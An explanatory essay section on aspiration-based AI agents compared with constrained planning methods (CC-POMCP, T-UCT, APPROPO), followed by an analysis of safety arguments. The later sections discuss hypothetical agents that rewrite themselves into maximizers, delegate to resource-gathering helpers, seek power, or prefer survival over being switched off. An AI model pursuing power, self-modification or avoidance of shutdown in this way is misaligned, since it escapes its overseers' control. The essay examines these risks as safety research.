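Beutler and Ross (1985), in *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint*, studied the long-run average reward under one cost limit. They proved that the best policy is either deterministic or chooses between two deterministic policies at every step with the same fixed probability. They found this probability by a continuity argument, much like the one for an agent that takes the highest-valued action with a fixed probability q. In a note added in proof, they reported the stronger result that an optimal policy has to randomize between two actions in at most one state. *Randomized and past-dependent policies for Markov decision processes with multiple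 constraints* extends this result to K constraints, with randomization in at most K states.

The problem becomes much harder if the policy can't randomize. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* proves that it is NP-hard to decide whether some deterministic memoryless policy has exactly a given discounted return. The proof turns a network of N points into an environment where the agent moves along the links and earns 1 each time it leaves the starting point. Its return is 1 / (1 − γ^N) only if it comes back after exactly N moves, having visited every point once. Finding such a tour is a well-known hard problem. The post also notes that randomized decisions can be hard to justify to customers because they are difficult to explain. A policy that randomizes in one known state might be easier to defend than the basic algorithm, which may randomize at every step.

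### Why a price per apple is not enough

A designer could also try to replace the target with a fixed bonus per apple, which the butler weighs against wear. If the bonus is slightly below ¼ unit of wear, the best policy is to stay at home. If it is slightly above, the best policy is to take the bus and buy six apples, which yields 4 apples on average. At exactly ¼, the two policies are equally good, and to average 2.5 apples the butler must choose between them at random, taking the bus with probability 5/8.

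This bonus is a Lagrange multiplier, the weight given to a constraint when it is added to the objective. The right weight narrows the choice to a few tied policies, but the planner still has to mix them in the right proportion. The tree search that Lee and colleagues introduced in 2018 finds both the weight and the proportion.

### Tree search with a cost limit

The linear program has a variable for every state–action pair, so it becomes impractical in very large environments. Monte Carlo tree search avoids listing all the states by simulating many possible continuations from the current state. It stores their average outcomes in a tree and runs more simulations on promising branches. After each real action, the search starts again from the new state, so a planner with a cost limit needs a rule for how much of the limit remains.

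*Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Constrained POMDPs* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2018) presents CC-POMCP, an algorithm for environments that the agent can only partly observe. The search maximizes the reward minus λ times the cost, where λ is a Lagrange multiplier, not a relative aspiration. It raises λ when the estimated cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below. When several actions are nearly tied, the agent chooses randomly among them, with probabilities set so that the expected cost meets the limit.

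Let Q_C(a) be the estimated total cost of the chosen action and c(a) its average immediate cost. If the mixture meets the limit exactly, the update amounts to

new limit = (Q_C(a) − c(a)) / γ.

This resembles the subtraction rule but subtracts the average immediate cost rather than the actual one. Lee and colleagues prove that, given enough simulations and an assumption about the accuracy of the search, the multiplier λ either is close to its best value or moves towards it. This does not guarantee that the agent stays within its limit over a whole episode.

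*Threshold UCT* (Kurečka, Nevyhoštěný and colleagues, 2024) gives a counterexample. An action incurs no cost and leads to one of two states with equal probability. In the first, the agent can choose how much expected cost to accept; in the second, it always incurs a cost of 1. Given a limit of 0.5, CC-POMCP applies the same limit in both states, so it incurs 0.5 in the first and 1 in the second, an average of 0.75. To stay within the limit, it would have to incur no cost in the first state. The subtraction rule fails in the same way when it leaves the butler's target at 2.5 whether or not the bus is late.

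Their own algorithm, T-UCT, estimates a curve for each node of the search tree that gives the highest expected reward for every expected cost. The curve consists of straight segments between corner points. For the butler, with wear as the cost and apples as the reward, the corners at home are 0 apples for 0 wear, 4 for 1, and 6 for 2. If the limit is Δ, the agent finds the nearest corner costs on either side, c_l and c_h, and takes the action for the higher one with probability

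(Δ − c_l) / (c_h − c_l).

This is the basic algorithm's formula for p with costs in place of action aspirations. With a wear limit of 1.5, the butler walks half the time and takes the bus half the time, always buys six, and averages 5 apples. T-UCT minimizes cost if even the lowest cost is above the limit. If the limit is too loose to restrict its choice, it maximizes reward.

After an action, T-UCT divides its cost allowance among the possible next states so that the immediate costs plus the probability-weighted shares equal the allowance. Of these divisions, it chooses the one with the highest expected reward. For example, an agent may spend one euro on average and is equally likely to reach a cheap market, with three apples per euro, or an expensive one, with one apple per euro. It can spend up to two euros at either. T-UCT allots two euros to the cheap market and none to the expensive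 one, which buys three apples on average. Rescaling ignores what the money buys and would allot one euro to each market, which also uses one euro on average but buys only two apples.

T-UCT has two further rules for when its estimates are wrong. If the allowance is larger than the agent can put to use, T-UCT spreads the surplus over the possible next states in case the costs are higher than estimated. If the allowance is too small for any policy, T-UCT assigns the whole shortfall to the state that occurs. Under all these rules, the immediate cost plus the new limit is on average no larger than the old limit, and a limit that was feasible according to the estimates remains so. Dumas's proof for aspirations uses nearly the same two conditions, but the first is an equality.

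Kurečka and colleagues prove that if some policy can meet the limit Δ, then for any ε > 0, T-UCT keeps the expected cost at or below Δ + ε given enough simulations per decision. The theorem does not specify how many simulations are enough. It also sets no lower bound on the cost, so an agent whose expected cost is far below Δ would satisfy it too.

T-UCT was tested on mazes with gold and traps and on a model of Manhattan with about 10²¹ states, with 300 runs per configuration. In Manhattan, the agent earned a reward for each maintenance job it reached and incurred a cost if it arrived late. With the longest thinking time, T-UCT kept its average cost within the limit in 75 per cent of configurations, compared with 94 per cent for CC-POMCP and 25 per cent for RAMCP, which searches for reward alone and then solves a linear program over the search tree. However, CC-POMCP stayed within the limit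 by refusing almost all the jobs, and T-UCT earned up to ten times as much reward.

The 75 per cent is less worrying than it looks, because an agent whose expected cost exactly equals its limit will exceed that limit in about half of all samples. Under a statistical test that allowed an excess of 0.05, T-UCT satisfied the limit in every Manhattan configuration, and RAMCP did so in 45 per cent.

T-UCT could also aim for an exact return if apples counted as both the reward and the cost, since the most apples the butler can get while averaging at most 2.5 is 2.5. But the curve would then be a straight line from 0 to 6, with corners only at its ends. T-UCT mixes the corners of a curve, so the butler would again toss one coin to choose between maximizing and minimizing, which gives the highest possible variance. Clipping instead gives each action the nearest value it can reach.

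Gan and Mandal's 2026 method for reaching target pairs of reward and cost continues this line of work. Unlike T-UCT, it also limits future costs in particular states.

### Learning to reach a convex set

*Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints* (Miryoosefi, Brantley and colleagues, 2019) addresses a goal very close to that of Dima and colleagues. The agent observes several quantities whose expected discounted totals must fall in a given convex set, and it does not know the transition probabilities.

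APPROPO treats the task as a repeated game. In each round, one player sets weights that combine the quantities into a single reward, and the other, an ordinary reinforcement learner, finds a good policy for that reward. APPROPO then measures the policy's average totals and shifts the weights to penalize the direction in which the totals miss the target set. After T rounds, it has T policies. At the start of each episode, the agent draws one at random and follows it to the end.

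If the set is reachable, the distance between it and the agent's expected totals after T rounds is at most ε₀ + 2ε₁ plus a term proportional to 1/√T. Here ε₀ is the reinforcement learner's error and ε₁ is the error in measuring the totals. More rounds reduce only the 1/√T term, and cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many rounds.

If the only quantity is apples and the target is 2.5, the weight can only favour more apples or fewer. Leaving discounting aside, a learner that fully optimizes each reward will return either the policy where the butler walks and buys six apples or the one where he stays at home. The final agent then chooses at random between the maximizing and minimizing policies, as in the proof of the reachability lemma. A variant of APPROPO lets the learner stop as soon as its policy is good enough, so it might return a policy where the butler buys three apples every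 day.

Miryoosefi and colleagues used this variant in their experiments, on a small grid where a rover has to reach a goal without hitting rocks. The rover had to keep the discounted probability of hitting a rock to at most 0.2 and reach a minimum reward. It met both conditions after about 8,000 steps of experience. When they added a constraint that the comparison method could not enforce, the rover also spread its visits more evenly over part of the grid.

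Dima and colleagues expect their approach to need far fewer learning passes than APPROPO. They conjecture that the number of passes grows linearly with the number of quantities, whereas APPROPO may need on the order of 1/ε² passes to bring its error below ε. For an error of 0.01, that is about 10,000 passes, up to a constant factor.

The comparison somewhat favors aspirations. The linear figure covers the passes needed to find the reference policies but leaves out errors in their learned values, which also shift the aspiring agent's expected return. The figure for APPROPO is also a worst case. With one quantity, one maximizing and one minimizing policy are enough to calculate the right mixture, and APPROPO already stores earlier policies for reuse.

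### What aspiration propagation adds

So mixing two options on either side of a number and then passing an adjusted number to the next state was an established technique before 2023. Lee and colleagues trace their cost update to earlier work in dynamic programming. The 2024 aspiration paper discusses APPROPO but not constrained tree search, and *Threshold UCT* does not mention aspirations, so the two lines of work appear to have developed separately.

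When several policies meet the target, a constrained planner chooses among them by maximizing a second quantity, as when the butler stayed at home more often to reduce wear. A linear program can be solved without an objective, but the solver then returns one solution, often a corner, for reasons unrelated to the task. The basic algorithm instead leaves the choice of candidates open in every state. If the butler finds the road flooded, it can change which actions it prefers mid-episode, as long as the flood doesn't change the model's probabilities. A policy from the linear program is fixed from the start, and changing it safely would require solving the program again from the current state.

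Aspiration propagation also needs less computation per decision than T-UCT. It stores two numbers per state and two per action, and the same numbers work for every target. T-UCT stores whole curves, which can gain corners with every branch of the tree. In the small maze with deadly traps, T-UCT ran about 320 simulations per decision in the time CC-POMCP took to run 950. T-UCT must also consider all possible next states together to divide its allowance, whereas rescaling uses only the one that occurs.

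The savings depend on already having the two numbers for each state. The basic algorithm computes them in a backward pass through the whole model, which is impossible for the 10²¹ states of the Manhattan test. CC-POMCP and T-UCT need only a simulator and explore the part of the tree near the current state. An aspiring agent could estimate its intervals by a similar search, but its expected return would then be only as accurate as those estimates.

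## What exact targeting does for safety

A constrained planner chooses among the suitable policies by maximizing a second quantity. An aspiring agent can use that choice to be cautious, and this is SatisfIA's main safety argument. Usually only one policy, or a few nearly equivalent ones, maximizes the return, so a user who asks for the maximum has to accept whatever else that policy does. But many policies average 2.5 apples, so an agent with that target can pick a cautious one.

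### Counting the policies that remain

SatisfIA supports the argument by counting dimensions. Treat each policy as a point whose coordinates are its action probabilities. The apple-shopping butler has two free probabilities at home, because the third has to bring the sum to 1, and one at the market. Its policies therefore fill a three-dimensional prism. If the butler walks with probability w, takes the bus with probability b and buys six apples with probability q, its expected return is

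3 · (w + ⅔b) · (1 + q).

Only one corner of the prism gives the maximum expected return of 6. The policies that average exactly 2.5 form a surface through the prism, so they take up none of its volume. Those that average between 2 and 3 fill about 35 per cent of it.

If the space of policies has D dimensions, a point target typically leaves D − 1 of them and an interval leaves all D. An environment with 20 states and three actions in each has a 40-dimensional policy space, so requiring an exact expected return removes one dimension of 40. A point target therefore leaves most of the freedom to choose a policy, unless the target lies at an end of the feasibility interval, where only maximizing or minimizing policies can meet it.

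The count includes every policy that meets the target, but the algorithms use only some of them. SatisfIA's interval algorithm always achieves the midpoint on average, so with an order for 2 to 3 apples it stays on the surface for 2.5 and never uses the extra dimension that the interval adds. The rule of Dima and colleagues does use it, because the average it achieves depends on the agent's free choices. With a target of 2.5, the basic algorithm can produce only the bus plan, the "stay or walk" plan and mixtures of the two, which form a one-dimensional curve on the surface.

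We also can't tell from the number of dimensions how many of the remaining policies are safe. Heitzig accepts that unsafe ways of reaching a target may be too common for a random choice to avoid them. The project therefore aims to guide the choice with explicit safety criteria.

### Averages that hide disasters

An AI system can meet its target exactly on average and still cause a disaster. SatisfIA's *Aspiration based designs 2 formal framework basic algorithm* gives a climate example. If a user asks for the pre-industrial global mean temperature, a system that chooses at random, once, between maximizing and minimizing the temperature would cause either a runaway greenhouse effect or an ice age. For instance, if it could warm the planet by 30 degrees or cool it by 6, it would achieve an average change of zero by warming with probability 1/6 and cooling with probability 5/6.

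The team uses the example to argue against the coin toss, and clipping makes the basic algorithm avoid such gambles when a more moderate action is available. But the guarantee does not rule them out, since the coin toss meets the condition V^π(s₀) = E just as exactly. To exclude the gamble, the user has to specify more than an average. SatisfIA lists, as one possible generalization, an order for apples that also limits the standard deviation to 3 and keeps the 5 per cent quantiles of the stock and of the number of surviving humans at or above 10 and 8 billion, respectively.

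The algorithm for several quantities can already solve part of this problem. If the state records the temperature change so far, the planner can treat the square of the final change as a second quantity and cap its average at, say, 1. This excludes the gamble above, whose average squared change is 180. However, the cap still allows up to a 4 per cent chance of a change of five degrees or more. That is far too high for a catastrophe, and the user would do better to limit the probability of a large change directly.

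Either way, the user has to think of the danger in advance. For example, an agent could hold the temperature steady and still ruin the rainfall, and no condition on temperature would prevent that.

### Extremes on the way to a moderate target

A moderate target can also lead to extreme behaviour under the basic algorithm. Suppose the household orders 4 apples, two thirds of the maximum. The intervals for "walk" and "bus" both contain 4. If the butler walks, it arrives at the market with an aspiration of 4 and buys six apples with probability 1/3. If it takes the bus, 4 is the top of the interval [2, 4], so λ is 1, the aspiration at the market is 6, and the butler has to maximize. If it draws each candidate at random from the actions that qualify, it takes the bus on half of all days.

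Clipping has the same effect whenever the state aspiration lies outside the interval of the action the agent takes, as when the butler with a target of 2.5 had to minimize after walking. The agent can then use the safety criteria only to break ties. A single step can therefore remove the freedom that the dimension count implied at the start of the episode.

A designer can have the agent avoid actions that would put its aspiration at or near the end of an interval when other candidates are available. In the example of an order for 4 apples, walking is the only action left. If every candidate would put the aspiration at or near an end, taking the intervals from two moderate reference policies still helps, but the designer has to decide which policies are moderate enough.

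### Turning into a maximizer

In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), Stuart Armstrong objects that a satisficer able to rewrite itself may turn itself into a maximizer. Replacing a satisficer with a maximizer of the same utility function can't lower the expected utility, because the maximizer always makes the choice with the highest expected utility. If the satisficer's own plan for reaching its threshold is complicated and rewriting itself is simple, rewriting is the easier way to reach the threshold.

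A comment on Armstrong's post describes a game show in which a satisficer can reach its target only by rewriting itself as a maximizer. Sally the satisficer wants at least 9 paperclips in expectation. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8. If she wins, the host offers her 9, which she can turn down for 10. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so before the toss she expects only 8.5. As a maximizer she would take the 10 and expect 9, so she turns herself into one.

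An aspiring agent could reach an expected return of 9 without rewriting itself. Its feasibility interval before the toss is [8.5, 9], and rescaling would give it an aspiration of 8 after a loss and 10 after a win. It would therefore refuse the first prize, but only because a target at the top of the interval requires maximizing. With a target of 8.75, its aspiration after a win would be 9.5, and it would choose between the two prizes with equal probability. A maximizer would average 9 and miss this target, so the agent would have no reason to rewrite itself as one.

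Armstrong reached a similar conclusion in *not all non maximisers become maximisers* (2017). The post describes a "doubly-bounded satisficer", which tries to keep the expected value of a utility function U between two bounds. In general it won't turn itself into a maximizer of U, because that could push the expected value above the upper bound. Armstrong qualifies this with "at least not directly". When outcomes are certain, for example, the agent could become a maximizer of a different function, which is 1 if U lands between the bounds and 0 otherwise.

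The butler could also meet a target of 2.5 by handing control to an apple maximizer with probability 5/12 and switching itself off otherwise, which is the same as the earlier coin toss. An agent might build a helper that keeps gathering resources after the episode ends, when they no longer count towards the return. SatisfIA acknowledges that a ban on maximizing would need a second rule against causing other agents to maximize, but leaves that rule outside the project for now.

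### Seeking power

The AI researcher Alexander Turner has a more general argument, which Turner and Tadepalli (2022) illustrate with the video game Pac-Man in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. Suppose the game can end in three ways: the player dies at once, reaches a cherry, or reaches an apple. There are six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes. A maximizer chooses death in two of them and stays alive in the other four, because a living player can reach more outcomes.

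The same reasoning applies to any *retargetable* decision rule. A rule is retargetable if, for every setting that leads to the smaller group of outcomes, rearranging the utilities can give n different settings that lead to the larger group. Turner and Tadepalli prove that at least n times as many settings then lead to the larger group as to the smaller one. Survival and resources keep more outcomes within reach, so most settings favour them. The result covers every rule that depends only on the expected utility of outcomes. Turner applies it to satisficers and to agents that judge a plan by how close its expected utility is to a set value, which is similar to what an aspiring agent does.

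Heitzig answers that the argument seems to assume a random choice from some set of policies, whereas SatisfIA aims to choose policies using safety criteria. The objection about randomness is mistaken, because the theorem also covers maximizers, which do not choose at random. The point about safety criteria is sound, because they add information other than expected utility.

Pac-Man can illustrate both parts. Let the agent have a target of 5, and let each outcome be a single action. Each row of the table stands for two of the six assignments:

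| Utility of death | Probability of death, candidates drawn at random | Probability of death, criterion favours death as far as the target allows |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 3/4 | 1 |
| 0 | 1/8 | 1/2 |

With random candidates, survival is more likely than death in four of the six assignments, as it was for the maximizer. With the criterion, survival is never more likely than death. A preference for death makes little sense in a game, but the equivalent preference for letting people switch the agent off could be useful.

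Heitzig's reply therefore holds only if the criteria work. The SatisfIA team is wary of relying on them too heavily, because an imperfect combination of criteria is itself a misspecified objective. This is another reason the team uses soft random choice. But the more randomly the agent chooses, the closer it comes to the case in the middle column, where it again tends towards survival.

An agent with a limited goal may also want power to make success more certain. Heitzig proposes specifying a probability of success well below 100 per cent, so that meeting the target doesn't turn into maximizing that probability. An agent that has to succeed with probability 0.95 gains nothing by seizing resources to reach 0.99. But if it could reach only 0.90 without those resources, it would need them to meet the target. Heitzig also suggests two safeguards that are not part of the algorithm: a system should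 reject tasks that conflict with other people's goals, and a human jury could approve the plans of the most powerful systems.

Some philosophers doubt that theorems about power show much danger. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates the claim that power would help with many goals from the much stronger claim that many agents would pursue it until they had permanently disempowered humanity. Money helps with most of a person's goals, yet few people would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they care about other things too. Thorstad argues that the stronger claim does not follow from the 2021 theorem by Turner and colleagues, on which most later theorems build. If this is right, Turner's objection to aspirations is much weaker, and so is one of the reasons for avoiding maximizers.

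### Whether every coherent agent maximizes something

Another objection is that every capable agent must maximize something. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences between gambles satisfy a few axioms acts as if it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function. On this view, an aspiring agent also maximizes some utility function.

Heitzig replies that in this sense every deterministic program is a maximizer. If a program returns P(x) for the input x, define

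f(x, y) = 1 if y = P(x), and 0 otherwise.

The program's output always maximizes f, but the program never searched for a maximum, and one can write f down only after seeing what the program does. A thermostat also maximizes such a function. The reply shows that the existence of such a function doesn't by itself make an agent dangerous, but not that an agent is safe if it doesn't search, because its behaviour affects people however it arises.

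Another answer to the objection is that an exact target violates the axioms. The expected utility of a gamble lies between the utilities of its possible results, so a gamble can't be better than all of them. Yet a butler that has a target of 2.5 apples, and can only stay at home or fetch three, prefers fetching them with probability 5/6, which yields 2.5 apples on average, to either staying or going for certain.

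Critics often warn that others can exploit an agent that breaks the axioms. Suppose the butler has rolled its die and has to stay at home. If it still wanted 2.5 apples on average, it would pay for another roll. Under aspiration propagation, its aspiration drops to 0 once it has chosen to stay, so it has no reason to make this particular trade.

### Safety criteria and the evidence so far

Dima and colleagues propose two safety criteria in addition to the one-step scores. *Disordering potential* is the highest entropy of the future sequence of states and actions that the agent could cause, so penalising it keeps the agent away from positions where a malfunction could create chaos. A recursion like the Bellman equations computes it. In the shopping environment, it is log 3 for taking the bus, log 2 for walking and 0 for staying at home. The second criterion uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence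 to measure how far the agent departs from a default policy, such as one learned from people doing similar tasks. The divergence becomes large when the agent favours actions that the default policy rarely takes.

Even in this small environment, the criteria can conflict. Disordering potential makes walking look safer than the bus, because nobody can predict whether the bus will be late, while the "power" penalty in SatisfIA's software makes the bus look safer. Designers who include both have to decide how much weight to give each, because the theory doesn't specify it.

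No published experiment shows that aspiring agents behave more safely than maximizers, since the tests so far measured only returns and computing effort. Heitzig announced tests of whether maximizing an imperfect proxy does worse on the real aim than aiming for a moderate target, but the results do not seem to have appeared. Heitzig claims that giving an agent aspirations may be necessary for safety but is not a complete safety plan.
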